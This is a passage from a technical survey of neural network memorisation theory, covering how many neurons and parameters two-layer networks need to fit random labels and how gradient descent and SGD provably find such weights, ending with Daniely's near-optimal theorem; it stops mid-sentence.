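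In the running example, their theorem gives 200 neurons and 20,400 parameters, about twice the minimum for exact real labels.

The theorem covers activation functions that are analytic at some point, meaning that a power series describes them near it. If the function is a polynomial near that point, its degree must be high enough. In the running example, the cube meets this condition but the square does not. A network with square activations and biases can only compute quadratic polynomials in x. A quadratic polynomial in 100 variables has 5,151 coefficients, so the network cannot fit 10,000 arbitrary real labels, however many neurons it has.

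The same condition excludes the ReLU once m is larger than d, because the ReLU is a straight line near any point other than zero. This seems to be a limit of the proof, not of ReLU networks. Montanari and Zhong (2020), in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, computed the Jacobians of ReLU networks with random weights on random points in 20 dimensions, and found that the rank reached m almost as soon as qd did. A ReLU network is exactly linear in its hidden weights as long as no neuron switches on or off at a data point, so the doubling step works for it too. If the pattern in 20 dimensions holds generally, about 2m/d ReLU neurons are enough for random points, half the number in Bubeck and colleagues' construction.

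For 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, the constructions compare as follows:

| Construction | Activation | Labels | Neurons | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per point | any except polynomials | real | 10,000 | 1,020,000 |
| Baum | threshold | ±1 | 101 | about 10,300 |
| Yun and colleagues | ReLU | two classes | 408 | about 42,000 |
| Yun and colleagues | hard-tanh | two classes | 204 | about 21,000 |
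| Bubeck and colleagues | ReLU | real | 400 | 40,800 |
| Madden and Thrampoulidis | smooth | real | 200 | 20,400 |

### The price in weight size

Some of these small networks have enormous weights. Bubeck and colleagues measure this by the total weight, which adds up the size of each neuron's hidden weights and bias, multiplied by the size of its output weight:

total weight = |u_1| √(‖w_1‖² + b_1²) + … + |u_q| √(‖w_q‖² + b_q²)

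Here ‖w_i‖ is the length of the vector w_i and b_i is the neuron's bias. Doubling a ReLU neuron's hidden weights and bias while halving its output weight changes neither the network's function nor the total weight. Peter Bartlett showed in 1998 that the total weight is a better guide than the number of neurons to how well a network generalises to new data.

A network that fits random labels must have a total weight of at least order √m, however many neurons it has. To see why, suppose the labels are ±1 and the network's sum of squared errors is at most m/2. Let S be the sum of y_j h(x_j) over all the points, which measures how well the outputs agree with the labels. The sum of squared errors is at least m − 2S, so S must be at least m/4.

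S is also a sum of contributions from the individual neurons, and a single neuron's output cannot agree well with random labels. For a linear neuron, the contribution is w · (y_1 x_1 + … + y_m x_m) − b(y_1 + … + y_m). Both sums are random walks with m steps of length 1, so they typically have size √m, whereas perfect agreement would give m. A standard lemma extends this to the ReLU, whose slope is never more than 1. A neuron with a total weight of 1 can therefore contribute at most about 2√m to S. For S to reach m/4, the total weight must be at least √m/8, which is 12.5 in the running example.

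The ReLU version of Baum's network has a total weight far above this. Each derivative neuron divides by δ, so the total weight is at least about 1/δ, and δ has to be tiny because some points outside each group lie very close to the group's hyperplane. The nearest is typically about 1/(m√d) away, or 0.00001 in the running example. For points that near, v · x is often of order 1, because v needs a length of at least order √d to produce labels of ±1 on its own group. This makes 1/δ at least of order m√d, or 100,000. To get outputs near 1, the network subtracts numbers thousands of times larger.

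The total weight over all the groups is at least of order m²/√d. Ignoring constants, that is 10 million in the running example, compared with √m = 100 for the lower bound. The ratio of the two is m√(m/d), which exceeds m whenever there are more points than dimensions. The same paper's NTK network, which adds small perturbations to random hidden weights, still has a total weight of order m√m or more. The Jacobian argument also divides by a small number, ε, and Madden and Thrampoulidis's theorem gives no lower bound for ε.

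### The harmonic network

Bubeck and colleagues then built what they call the harmonic network, which keeps both the number of neurons and the total weight near their minimum. They add its neurons one at a time, and each new neuron only has to match the residuals (the differences between the labels and the current outputs) a little better than chance.

Suppose the network has residuals r_j at the points x_j, and a new neuron f satisfies Σ r_j f(x_j) ≥ α Σ r_j² and Σ f(x_j)² ≤ β Σ r_j². Adding (α/β)f to the network then multiplies the sum of squared errors by at most 1 − α²/β. Repeating this step about (β/α²) log(1/ε) times reduces that sum to a fraction ε of its starting value.

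It is difficult to find a neuron that agrees with the residuals and has small weights. A derivative neuron needs a small δ to suppress the terms in δ², δ³ and so on that arise when the weights change by δv. Bubeck and colleagues remove these terms with complex numbers. They perturb the weights by zv, where z is a complex number of size 1, divide the output by z, and average over all such z. The term of order k in the perturbation then carries a factor z^(k−1), which averages to zero unless k = 1. Only the first-order term remains, even though the perturbation is no longer small.

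The ReLU has no suitable extension to complex numbers, so the construction first uses a polynomial of degree k as the activation function. The similarity between two points then becomes the k-th power of their inner product, so with a high enough k, different points hardly interfere with one another. To return to the ReLU, the construction writes the real part of the complex polynomial as a sum of ordinary polynomials, each along a single real direction. Any smooth function along one direction can be written as an average over ReLU neurons with different biases and signs. Some neuron in the average must correlate with the residuals at least as well as the average does, and the network uses that neuron.

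The resulting theorem applies to nearly orthogonal points with bounded labels when m is at most a power of d. It gives a network with Õ(m/(dε)) neurons and, for a fixed ε, a total weight of Õ(√m). The average squared error, capped at 1 per point, is at most ε. With labels of ±1, this means that at most a fraction ε of the signs are wrong, as with the hinge loss.

High accuracy requires many neurons, because their number grows like 1/ε, whereas the NTK network needs only a factor of log(1/ε). The outputs of each new neuron have a sum of squares of order m however small the residuals have become, so later neurons add proportionally more noise, and Bubeck and colleagues did not know how to avoid this. With ε = 0.01, the leading term m/(dε) is 10,000 neurons in the running example, no better than one neuron per point. With ε = 1/m it is m²/d, or a million, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022)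 point out in *When Expressivity Meets Trainability*. The procedure also drops points whose residuals grow too large, which can exclude up to about d points.

The theorem multiplies the number of neurons by (log m)^(k² + k). The largest inner product in the running example is about 0.5, which requires a degree k of at least 17. Since log m is about 9.2, the factor is at least 9.2^306, or about 10^295. The theorem therefore describes how the network grows when d is very large, but gives no useful neuron count for 10,000 points in 100 dimensions.

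### Finding the weights

None of these existence proofs shows that SGD finds the weights. Baum's network uses threshold units, whose slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so the gradient for the hidden weights is zero and SGD cannot adjust them.

The ReLU version does have useful gradients. Yun and colleagues proved that, for smooth losses such as the squared error, SGD that starts close enough to weights that memorise the data quickly cuts the excess loss from order r² to order r⁴, where r is the starting distance from those weights. The start must at least be close enough that no neuron switches on or off at any data point between the start and the solution. In the hand-built network, the bends lie about 0.00001 from the data points they help fit, so a random start has practically no chance of being close enough.

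DasGupta and two co-authors (1994) proved that, for networks with a certain class of continuous activation functions, deciding whether a given small network can fit given labels is NP-complete. No efficient method can therefore be expected to find such weights in every case. The difficulty grows with the input dimension and disappears when the dimension is fixed. Their result concerns the worst data sets, however, and random points could be much easier.

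*When Expressivity Meets Trainability* proves that, for activations such as tanh, a network with 2m/d neurons has an exact solution arbitrarily close to its initial hidden weights. The proof requires a mirrored start, in which every neuron has a twin with the opposite output weight. In the paper's experiments on synthetic data, however, ordinary training from a standard start left narrow networks with a high loss.

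The Jacobian helps explain why. The gradient of the squared error with respect to the hidden weights is the transposed Jacobian times the list of errors. If the Jacobian has rank m, the gradient is zero only when all the errors are zero, so training can get stuck at a nonzero error only where the rank is below m. In the narrow networks, the Jacobian's smallest singular value, which is zero when the rank is below m, was close to zero where training stopped. When the experimenters used the mirrored start, kept the paired output weights opposite and confined the hidden weights to a ball around their starting values, gradient descent reached a low loss at every width they tried.

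## The first gradient descent proofs and the very large networks they required

Gradient descent cannot stop at a nonzero error if the Jacobian keeps rank m throughout training. In 2018 and 2019, several groups proved that the Jacobian does keep rank m in very wide networks that start from random weights. Yuanzhi Li and Yingyu Liang published the first such proof for ReLU networks, but it required the width to grow as the target error shrank, so it did not show that any finite network reaches zero error. Du, Zhai and colleagues (2018) removed that condition with a shorter argument in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, and others then refined the argument.

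### Following the outputs instead of the weights

Du and colleagues analysed a two-layer ReLU network with a factor of 1/√q in front of the sum:

h(x) = (1/√q) × [a_1 ReLU(w_1 · x) + … + a_q ReLU(w_q · x)]

The hidden weights start as independent draws from the standard normal distribution, so each w_i has a length of about √d. The output weights a_i are random signs that stay fixed while gradient descent changes the hidden weights to reduce the squared error. The labels can be any bounded numbers, and the points can be any unit vectors as long as no two are parallel.

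The proof tracks the m outputs on the training points, which follow a simpler law than the weights do. Write u for the list of outputs and y for the list of labels. With very small steps, the outputs change at the rate

du/dt = H (y − u)

where H is an m × m matrix with the entries

H_jk = (x_j · x_k) × (the share of neurons that are on for both x_j and x_k)

Each entry is the inner product of two gradients with respect to the hidden weights, one for the output at x_j and one for the output at x_k, so the matrix is a Gram matrix. This inner product, as a function of any two inputs, is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Arthur Jacot and two co-authors named in 2018 in a study of infinitely wide networks. The kernel measures how much a training step on one point changes the output at another.

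H is also the Jacobian times its own transpose, so the smallest eigenvalue of H is positive exactly when the Jacobian has rank m. This eigenvalue determines how fast the slowest-shrinking part of the error decreases.

At the start of training, the share of neurons that are on for both points in a pair approaches (π − angle)/2π as the network gets wider. This is 1/2 for a point paired with itself and 1/4 for two perpendicular points. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of the resulting limit matrix. Du and colleagues proved that λ is positive whenever no two points are parallel. For the 10,000 random points of the running example, λ is a little under 0.1.

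### Why the eigenvalue stays positive

With at least order (m²/λ²) log m neurons, the starting matrix H is close enough to its limit that its smallest eigenvalue is at least 3λ/4. While that eigenvalue stays above λ/2, the error falls exponentially:

‖y − u(t)‖² ≤ e^(−λt) ‖y − u(0)‖²

Because the error falls this fast, the weights don't move far. Each neuron's gradient carries a factor of 1/√q and shrinks with the error, so no neuron's weights move more than about m/(λ√q) during training. The outputs can still reach the labels because the small contributions of the q neurons add up.

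The weights affect H only by determining which neurons are on for which points. A neuron switches at x_j only if it moves farther than |w_i · x_j|, its starting distance from the switching point. That distance is the absolute value of a standard normal variable, so a fraction of at most about 0.8R of the neurons start within R of switching at a given point. If no neuron moves farther than R, an entry of H changes by at most about 1.6R on average.

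The weights move little because the eigenvalue stays large, and the eigenvalue stays large because the weights move little. The proof avoids this circularity by considering the first time any neuron moves a distance R. Until then the eigenvalue stays above λ/2, so no neuron has moved more than m/(λ√q). If the network is wide enough to make this bound smaller than R, no neuron ever moves that far.

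Du and colleagues could guarantee the eigenvalue only for R of order λ/m². In the running example, that is about 10^−9, while each neuron's weight vector has a length of about 10. The condition m/(λ√q) < λ/m² then gives

q > m⁶/λ⁴

up to a constant, or at least 10^24 neurons for 10,000 points. The proof also multiplies the width by 1/δ³, where δ is the probability of an unlucky start, so a failure rate of 1% costs another factor of a million.

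### The sizes in the early proofs

Daniely lists the network sizes that earlier work required for memorisation. The largest is from *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, 2018), which covers ReLU networks of any depth. *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (Zou and Gu, 2019) reduced it. Du and colleagues required a size of m⁶, as did *Global Convergence of Adaptive Gradient Methods for An Over-parameterized Neural Network* (Wu, Du and Ward, 2019), which studies methods that adjust their own step size. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2018) has the next largest size. The smallest is shared by *Over-parametrization for Learning and Generalization in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Song and Yang, 2019) and *Towards moderate overparameterization* (Oymak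 and Soltanolkotabi, 2019).

| Paper | Parameters, according to Daniely | For m = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | m^24 | 10^96 |
| Zou and Gu | m^8 | 10^32 |
| Du and colleagues; Wu and colleagues | m^6 | 10^24 |
| Du, Lee and colleagues | m^4 | 10^16 |
| Song and Yang; Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | m^2 | 10^8 |

Several of these exponents, including those from Du and colleagues and from Song and Yang, are for the number of neurons, so the number of parameters is larger by a factor of d. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi count parameters in their own work, but they describe the m⁴ result as a number of hidden units.

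Allen-Zhu and colleagues required only that the width be a sufficiently large polynomial in the number of points, the depth and the inverse of the smallest distance between two points, and they did not try to keep the polynomial small. Bresler and Nagaraj (2020), in *A Corrective View of Neural Networks*, give the exponent as 30 instead of 24. They also point out that several of the smaller bounds contain factors that depend on the data. In the running example, the factor 1/λ⁴ alone is more than 10,000.

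### Where the argument wastes parameters

The bound on switching determines the width. When H changes, its smallest eigenvalue can fall by at most the spectral norm of the change in H, which is the greatest length that matrix can give a vector of length 1. Du and colleagues bounded this norm by the sum of the absolute values of the matrix's m² entries. If each entry of H changes by R, that sum is m²R, but the spectral norm is at most mR.

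Song and Yang used the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is also at most mR. Each neuron can then move m times as far, up to order λ/m, before the eigenvalue could get too close to zero. Because the distance each neuron moves shrinks as 1/√q, this reduces the required width from m⁶/λ⁴ to m⁴/λ⁴. They also used the neurons' independence at initialisation to replace the factor 1/δ³ with a power of log(1/δ).

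The bound on movement is somewhat loose too, because it adds up the pulls of all m points on a neuron as though they had the same direction. Pulls from nearly orthogonal points have different directions, so their sum is shorter. Song and Yang expressed this with two quantities. The first, θ, is √m times the largest inner product between two points, and the second, α, limits how far the Gram matrix of a single random neuron can be from the average over all neurons. The width then needs to be of order m²α(α + θ²)/λ⁴, again with logarithmic factors.

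This is m² neurons only if α and θ stay bounded as m grows. Song and Yang's example is a set of exactly orthogonal points. That requires d ≥ m, and therefore at least m³ parameters. In the running example, θ is about 50 and α can reach about 120, which gives around 10^13 neurons.

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi avoided switching altogether by using smooth activation functions, whose slope changes gradually as the weights move. If D is the length of the total change in all the hidden weights, the Jacobian changes by at most a constant times √(m/d) × D/√q. For random points, D is of order √m and the Jacobian's smallest singular value starts at a constant size. The Jacobian therefore keeps rank m if √(m/d) × √m / √q is small, which means

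qd ≥ C m²

for some constant C. In the running example, with m² parameters, all the weights together start with a length of about 10,000 and move a distance of about 100. The number of steps is also modest, of order (m/d) log(1/ε) to reduce the relative error to ε, compared with (m/λ)² log(1/ε) in the proof of Du and colleagues.

For ReLU networks, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi needed m⁴/d² parameters. Both of their results for random points assume that m is at most a constant times d². The estimate behind these results uses products of pairs of coordinates, and 100 coordinates give only 5,050 different products, too few to tell 10,000 points apart. They note that products of more than two coordinates can be used instead, so the table below applies the formulas to the running example. The table leaves out constants, logarithms and the factor 1/λ⁴.

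| Result | Activation | Points | Neurons | Parameters in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | ReLU | no two parallel | m⁶/λ⁴ | 10^26 |
| Song and Yang | ReLU | no two parallel | m⁴/λ⁴ | 10^18 |
| Song and Yang, with α and θ | ReLU | nearly orthogonal | m²α(α + θ²)/λ⁴ | about 10^15 |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | ReLU | random | m⁴/d³ | 10^12 |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | smooth | random | m²/d | 10^8 |

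All five results allow arbitrary labels, so they cover coin-toss labels as a special case.

A much simpler procedure, which trains only the output weights and leaves the hidden weights at their random starting values, needs fewer neurons than any of them. Training is then an ordinary least-squares problem with no bad local minima. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi showed that about m neurons are enough for random points, up to logarithmic factors, and Bresler and Nagaraj proved a similar bound for any points that keep a minimum distance from one another. In the running example, this takes about a million parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. The procedure cannot do much better, because Cover's formula limits a network with fixed hidden weights to about two points per neuron.

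Training the hidden weights should improve on this, since there are 100 times as many of them. Near the start of training, the network is approximately a linear model with one coefficient per hidden weight, and a point's features are the gradients of the network's output with respect to those weights. This model can fit m labels once the matrix of these gradients, the Jacobian, has rank m, which Montanari and Zhong observed when the number of hidden weights, qd, was about m. Daniely cites a 2019 proof by Fiat and colleagues that, for the ReLU, the linear model can memorise m points with Õ(m) parameters. Most of the excess in the early proofs therefore comes from requiring the network to stay close to its linear approximation until training ends. Daniely's own Õ(m) theorem for SGD had to meet that requirement at a far smaller width.

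### Two cases that needed no such excess

Two special cases already had nearly optimal network sizes, and one was data whose two classes a single hyperplane can separate. For such data, Brutzkus, Globerson and colleagues (2017) proved in *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data* that SGD reaches a global minimum when the network uses the leaky ReLU. This activation multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of turning them into 0. Their guarantee for new data does not depend on the size of the network. However, random labels are rarely linearly separable beyond Cover's limit of two points per dimension.

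The other case is the square activation, σ(t) = t². Ge, Wang and Zhao (2019), in *Mildly Overparametrized Neural Nets can Memorize Training Data Efficiently*, considered a network with 2d + 2 neurons, half of them with output weight +1 and half with −1. They proved that gradient descent with occasional random noise can fit any labels on up to d(d+1)/2 points in general position. (Their version of that condition requires the products of pairs of coordinates to be linearly independent across the points.)

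Their proof shows that the loss has no bad local minima. Let r_j be the error at x_j, and suppose that some errors are not zero. The independence condition then guarantees a direction z for which the sum of r_j (z · x_j)² over the points is not zero. Each half of the network has d + 1 neurons in d dimensions, so its weight vectors are linearly dependent:

c_1 w_1 + … + c_{d+1} w_{d+1} = 0

for some coefficients whose squares add up to 1. Now add t c_i z to each w_i in that half, for a small number t. The terms proportional to t cancel, and the output at every x changes by exactly t²(z · x)², upwards if the half has positive output weights and downwards if it has negative ones. One of these two changes reduces the loss. Any point where the gradient is zero but the error is not is therefore a saddle point, and the random noise lets training escape from it.

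The network has 2d(d+1) hidden weights, or four per point when it memorises as many points as it can. In 100 dimensions, it has 202 hidden neurons and 20,200 hidden weights, and can memorise at most 5,050 points. The running example has 10,000 points, which would take at least 141 dimensions. Ge and colleagues extended the method to larger data sets by adding a layer of random, untrained neurons in front, which makes the network three layers deep. The argument does not carry over to other activation functions, because even two-layer networks can have bad local minima with them.

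### The objection to lazy training

Apart from these special cases, the proofs work only when the weights hardly move. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, called this lazy training and argued that it results more from the scale of the network's output than from its number of parameters.

In the network of Du and colleagues, the random signs make the starting output about 1 in size, but moving every neuron a distance of 1 in a helpful direction would change the output by about √q. Reaching labels of size 1 therefore takes movements of only about 1/√q, over which the gradients barely change. This is called lazy training. With a factor of 1/q in front of the sum instead of 1/√q, each neuron has to move a distance that does not shrink with the width, and training is no longer lazy. Chizat and colleagues proved that almost any smooth model with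 an initial output of zero trains lazily when its output is multiplied by a large enough constant. Lazy training makes fast convergence easy to prove, but the trained model is in effect linear in its parameters.

Chizat and colleagues tested whether practical networks train this way by training VGG-11, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with its true labels. A widened version reached 99.9% accuracy on the training images and 89.7% on new ones. When its output was multiplied by 10 million, which made training lazy, the same architecture reached only 61.0% on the training images and 61.7% on new ones. A method based on random features, which learns no features, had reached 84.2% on new images. They concluded that lazy training is unlikely to explain the success of neural networks on difficult tasks.

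Allen-Zhu and colleagues defend this kind of result by attributing most of the large polynomial factors to a worst-case treatment of the ReLU, and they expect much smaller factors for smooth activations. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's two bounds support this, at 10^8 parameters for smooth activations and 10^12 for the ReLU. Allen-Zhu and colleagues also argue that a network in this regime generalises at least as well as its NTK, and they point to their later work on three-layer networks, which learn functions that the NTK approach cannot. Chizat and colleagues accept that networks with standard starting weights become lazy as all their layers grow without limit, but claim that the networks that perform well are far from that limit.

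The 61.0% training accuracy is the relevant figure for memorising random labels, where accuracy on new data doesn't matter. The lazy network failed to fit the training set even though it had more parameters than examples. Chizat and colleagues trace this to a badly conditioned linear model, in which some eigenvalues of the Gram matrix are so small that the corresponding errors hardly shrink in any practical amount of training. The proofs are consistent with this because they guarantee only that the error falls at a rate of λ, however small λ is.

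Chizat and colleagues proved that lazy training converges to a local minimum when the network has too few parameters for the linear model to fit the data, even if much better weights exist farther from the starting weights. In one experiment, they trained a network of 50 neurons on 100-dimensional inputs to imitate a network of three neurons. SGD did well from small starting weights but settled at a higher loss from large ones, which make training lazy.

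## Daniely's proof that SGD memorises with nearly the minimum number of parameters

Daniely's proof also keeps the network close to its linear approximation, but it does so with large output weights instead of a very wide hidden layer. When these weights are large enough, a tiny change in the hidden weights changes the outputs by the size of a label, however few neurons there are. The hidden layer then only has to be wide enough for the linear model to fit the data.

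### The theorem

The theorem covers m = d^c random labelled points, where c is any constant above 1 (2 in the running example), and uses the hinge loss. The activation function can be any non-linear continuous function with bounded first and second derivatives, which may fail to exist at finitely many points. The ReLU and most sigmoids qualify.

For some choice of learning rate and starting scale, SGD then memorises a fraction 1 − ε of the points, with a probability that approaches 1 as m grows, using

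q = Õ(m/d) hidden neurons and T = Õ(m/ε²) steps.

The batch size can be anything. The network has Õ(m) parameters for any ε, so higher accuracy requires only more steps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, getting 99% of the labels right in the running example takes m/0.01², or 100 million, steps. Memorising every point requires ε below 1/m, which takes more than m³, or 10^12, steps. With one point per step, that is 100 million passes through the data.

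### Making the training linear

Daniely initialises the neurons in pairs. The two neurons in a pair share hidden weights w, drawn from the standard normal distribution, and have output weights B and −B, so the network's initial output is exactly zero on every input. Without this pairing, the initial output would have a size of about B√q, which would be much larger than the labels when B is large.

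Suppose training moves the first twin's hidden weights by v/B and the second's by z/B. The pair's output is then

B σ((w + v/B) · x) − B σ((w + z/B) · x) ≈ σ′(w · x) (v − z) · x

with an error that shrinks like 1/B. As B grows, the output becomes linear in v and z, and the network turns into a linear model whose features are the d numbers σ′(w · x)x for each pair. The learning rate has to shrink by a factor of B² to match. The gradient for the hidden weights contains a factor of B, so a step then changes w by an amount of order 1/B and changes v by an amount that does not depend on B. SGD trains the output weights too, but at this learning rate they hardly move.

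Daniely concludes that SGD on the network and SGD on the linear model end with almost the same expected loss when B is some polynomial in d, q, T, 1/η and 1/ε. In the 2019 version of the paper, he calls this "not hard to show" and gives no proof. A NeurIPS referee complained, apparently about this step, that a key lemma had only a proof sketch, which treated activations such as the ReLU ambiguously.

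For memorisation, the argument for the ReLU is short. The formula above is exact for a ReLU neuron unless it switches on or off at a data point. With 50 pairs and 10,000 points, there are 500,000 distances |w · x| to a switching point, and the smallest is typically about 0.000002. If B is large enough, no neuron moves that far in T steps, so the formula stays exact.

### A function that fits the labels

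It remains to show that the linear model has a solution with small weights. Let N = q/2 be the number of pairs, and let v(w) be a rule that assigns a change of weights to each pair on the basis of its starting weights w. The model then computes

f_N(x) = (1/N) [σ′(w_1 · x) v(w_1) · x + … + σ′(w_N · x) v(w_N) · x]

As N grows, this approaches the average over all starting weights, a fixed function f. The squared norm ‖f‖² is the smallest average of ‖v(w)‖² over the starting weights among all rules v that produce f. It measures how far the weights have to move.

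Daniely's choice of f raises the inner products between points to a power k:

f(x) = y_1 (x_1 · x)^k + … + y_m (x_m · x)^k

At the point x_j, the j-th term is exactly y_j, and the other m − 1 terms are interference. With k = 1, f is a single neuron whose weights are the sum of the points, each multiplied by its label, and the interference in the running example is about 10. Higher powers shrink small inner products but leave 1 unchanged, so the typical interference falls to 1.7 for k = 2, 0.38 for k = 3 and 0.10 for k = 4.

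The rule v(w) that produces f comes from Hermite polynomials. These are the polynomials h_0(t) = 1, h_1(t) = t, h_2(t) = (t² − 1)/√2 and so on, scaled so that for a standard normal t they all have a mean square of 1 and any two of them are uncorrelated. The slope of the activation function is a weighted sum of them:

σ′(t) = a_0 h_0(t) + a_1 h_1(t) + a_2 h_2(t) + …

For two unit vectors x and x′, the average of h_n(w · x) h_n(w · x′) over random w is (x · x′)^n, and for two different Hermite polynomials the average is zero. The term h_{k−1} in σ′ can therefore produce the power k − 1, and the remaining factor of x_i · x comes from the feature vector itself. The rule is

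v(w) = (1/a_{k−1}) [y_1 h_{k−1}(w · x_1) x_1 + … + y_m h_{k−1}(w · x_m) x_m]

This is again a sum of the points multiplied by their labels, but each pair of neurons now also weights each point x_i by a polynomial in w · x_i. The pairs therefore hold different mixtures of the points, and most of the interference cancels when the network averages over the pairs.

The rule requires a_{k−1} to be non-zero. Infinitely many of these coefficients are non-zero for any activation function that is not a polynomial, so a suitable k always exists. The slope of the ReLU is a step from 0 to 1, whose only non-zero coefficients are a_0 and the odd-numbered ones, so k must be 1 or an even number.

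The squared norm of f is 1/a_{k−1}² times the sum of y_i y_j (x_i · x_j)^k over all pairs of points. The terms with i = j add up to m. Daniely bounds the other terms, of which there are about m², using the largest inner product, which is of order √(log m / d), and allowing for the worst case in which they all have the same sign. Leaving out logarithms and writing m = d^c, their sum is at most m²/d^(k/2) = d^(2c − k/2), which is below 1/d when k > 4c + 2. The same condition makes the interference from the other points vanish as d grows, so f(x_j) approaches y_j at every point while ‖f‖² stays of order m.

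In the running example, the condition requires k to be at least 11, or 12 for the ReLU. The worst-case estimate is still too weak at this size. With a largest inner product of 0.5, it bounds the interference only by 10,000 × 0.5^11, or about 5, although the actual interference is already down to 0.1 at k = 4. For the ReLU, a large k also raises the norm, because 1/a_{k−1}² rises from about 38 at k = 4 to about 280 at k = 12.

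### Why one neuron can count as d features

A finite network only approximates f, because it averages over N starting weights instead of all of them. In the usual random features method, each random w supplies one number as a feature, and the mean squared error is at most C²‖f‖²/N, where C is the largest slope of the activation function (1 for the ReLU). Here each w supplies d numbers and d adjustable coefficients, so we might expect the error to be d times smaller for the same N.

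Daniely shows that it does when the data points spread over all directions. The contribution of one pair at x is σ′(w · x) v(w) · x. Its square can reach C²‖v(w)‖² if x points in the same direction as v(w), and the usual bound allows for this at every point. But a fixed vector v(w) cannot line up with points in many directions at once. If the points spread evenly, the average of (v(w) · x)² over the data is only ‖v(w)‖²/d. The error bound therefore gains a factor of d:

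average squared error ≤ R²C²‖f‖² / (Nd)

R measures how unevenly the data are spread. A distribution is R-bounded if the average of (u · x)² is at most R²/d for every unit vector u. The uniform distributions on the sphere, on the corners of a cube, and on any d perpendicular unit vectors all have R = 1. A large random sample from the sphere has R close to 1, and R is about 1.1 for the 10,000 points of the running example.

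If every data point is the same, R is √d and the gain disappears, while intermediate cases lose part of it. In 100 dimensions, for example, if one direction carries a quarter of the average squared length, R² is at least 25, which multiplies the number of parameters by at least 25. One referee of Daniely's paper asked whether real data sets such as ImageNet are bounded in this sense, and another argued that R is close to √d in the most common real cases.

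### Getting every point right

The error bound above is an average over the points. With ‖f‖² of order m, it gives an average squared error of order m/(qd), which is small once the network has somewhat more than m parameters. But a single point with an error of 1 adds only 1/m to the average, so ruling out even one such point requires an average below 1/m. This takes m² parameters, or m²/d neurons. In the running example that is a million neurons, the same as in Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's bound for smooth activation functions.

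Daniely reduces this to about m/d neurons by using more than the variance. Take one pair with starting weights w and consider its contribution at x_j:

Y = (1/a_{k−1}) σ′(w · x_j) [y_1 h_{k−1}(w · x_1) (x_1 · x_j) + … + y_m h_{k−1}(w · x_m) (x_m · x_j)]

Because the labels are independent and uniformly random, the sum is a random walk with m steps. Each step is about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors, so Y is about √(m/d). Daniely first proves this for a fixed w and random data, then deduces that for almost every data set it holds for almost every w.

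The output of the network at x_j is the average of N independent copies of Y, and it differs from f(x_j) by about √(m/(dN)). In the running example, a single pair is off by about 10 where the label is 1, and averaging over N pairs divides the error by √N. Outside rare cases, the copies have a known maximum size, so the probability of a large error falls exponentially as N grows. Keeping the error small at all m points at once therefore requires increasing N by only a factor logarithmic in m, whereas the variance bound would require a factor of m.

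The resulting weights have squared length Õ(m) and give f_N(x_j) close to y_j at every point, using N = Õ(m/d) pairs. The random walk needs coin-toss labels, so this argument does not extend to labels that someone chooses after seeing the points.

### How SGD finds a good solution

The linear model has a convex loss, so a standard argument shows that SGD does nearly as well as any fixed solution. Let V be the list of all the changes v, scaled so that every feature vector has a length of at most C, and let V* be the solution above. On average over the random batches, each step with learning rate η changes the squared distance to V* by at most

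−2η (current loss − loss of V*) + η²C²

While the current loss is much higher than the loss of V*, the distance has to shrink. SGD starts at V = 0, where the squared distance is ‖V*‖², and the distance cannot fall below zero. Adding up T steps gives

average loss over the steps ≤ loss of V* + ‖V*‖²/(2ηT) + ηC²/2

The best learning rate is η = ‖V*‖/(C√T), which makes the last two terms sum to C‖V*‖/√T. Multiplying V* by a number slightly above 1 makes its hinge loss zero. Since ‖V*‖² is Õ(m), Õ(m/ε²) steps bring the average loss below ε, which proves the theorem.

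The bound applies to the average over all steps, and the last step could be worse than that average, so the algorithm returns the weights from a random step. In practice, one could measure the training error during training and keep the best step, which is at least as good as the average.

This argument gives m³ steps for perfect memorisation because it treats the hinge loss like any other convex loss. The perceptron, an older algorithm for linear models, changes the weights only when it gets a sign wrong. If V* gives every point an output of the right sign and a size of at least 1, a classical argument limits the number of changes to C²‖V*‖², which is Õ(m) here. Every pass through the data with an error includes at least one change, so the perceptron, applied to the linear model, would memorise every point within Õ(m) passes, or Õ(m²) steps. In the running example that is about 10^8 steps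 instead of 10^12, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

### The general theorem for kernels

Random labels are one case of a wider result. The linear model has the kernel

K(x, x′) = (x · x′) × the average of σ′(w · x) σ′(w · x′) over random w

which is the part of the NTK that comes from the hidden weights. Consider all functions whose norm, as defined above, is at most M. Daniely proves that, for any R-bounded distribution of data, SGD from the same kind of start reaches an expected loss within ε of the best of these functions, using

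q = Õ(M²R²/(dε²)) neurons and T = O(M²/ε²) steps.

When R is constant, the network has Õ(M²/ε²) parameters. Daniely states that the number of examples is optimal up to a constant factor, and that the network size is optimal except for logarithmic factors and the dependence on ε. Each step can use a new example, so the theorem also covers performance on new data.

For the ReLU, the functions SGD can learn include even polynomials of bounded degree. A polynomial whose squared coefficients add up to M² has a norm of order M, so SGD can learn it with Õ(M²/ε²) parameters. Some such polynomials need at least order M² parameters.

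For m random labels, M² is of order m, so the general theorem gives Õ(m/ε²) parameters. That is close to optimal for a fixed ε such as 1/10, but memorising every point would take m³ parameters under this bound, or 10^12 in the running example. The extra argument about every point removes ε from the network size. Montanari and Zhong summarise Daniely's result as needing m/ε² parameters, which is the general theorem's bound rather than the sharper one for memorisation.

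### How much the word "almost" covers

The "almost" in the paper's title, which describes memorisation with "(almost) no over-parameterization", refers to logarithmic factors. They come from the argument about every point, which requires N to exceed m/d by a factor of order (log m)^(k + 2). The Hermite polynomial h_{k−1} accounts for k − 1 of these logarithms, because it can be as large as (log m)^((k−1)/2) at the rare points where w · x_i is large. The inner products between points, the random walk over the points and the average over the neurons each add one more.

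Since k has to be above 4c + 2, the power increases with the number of points. For d = 100, it comes to the following:

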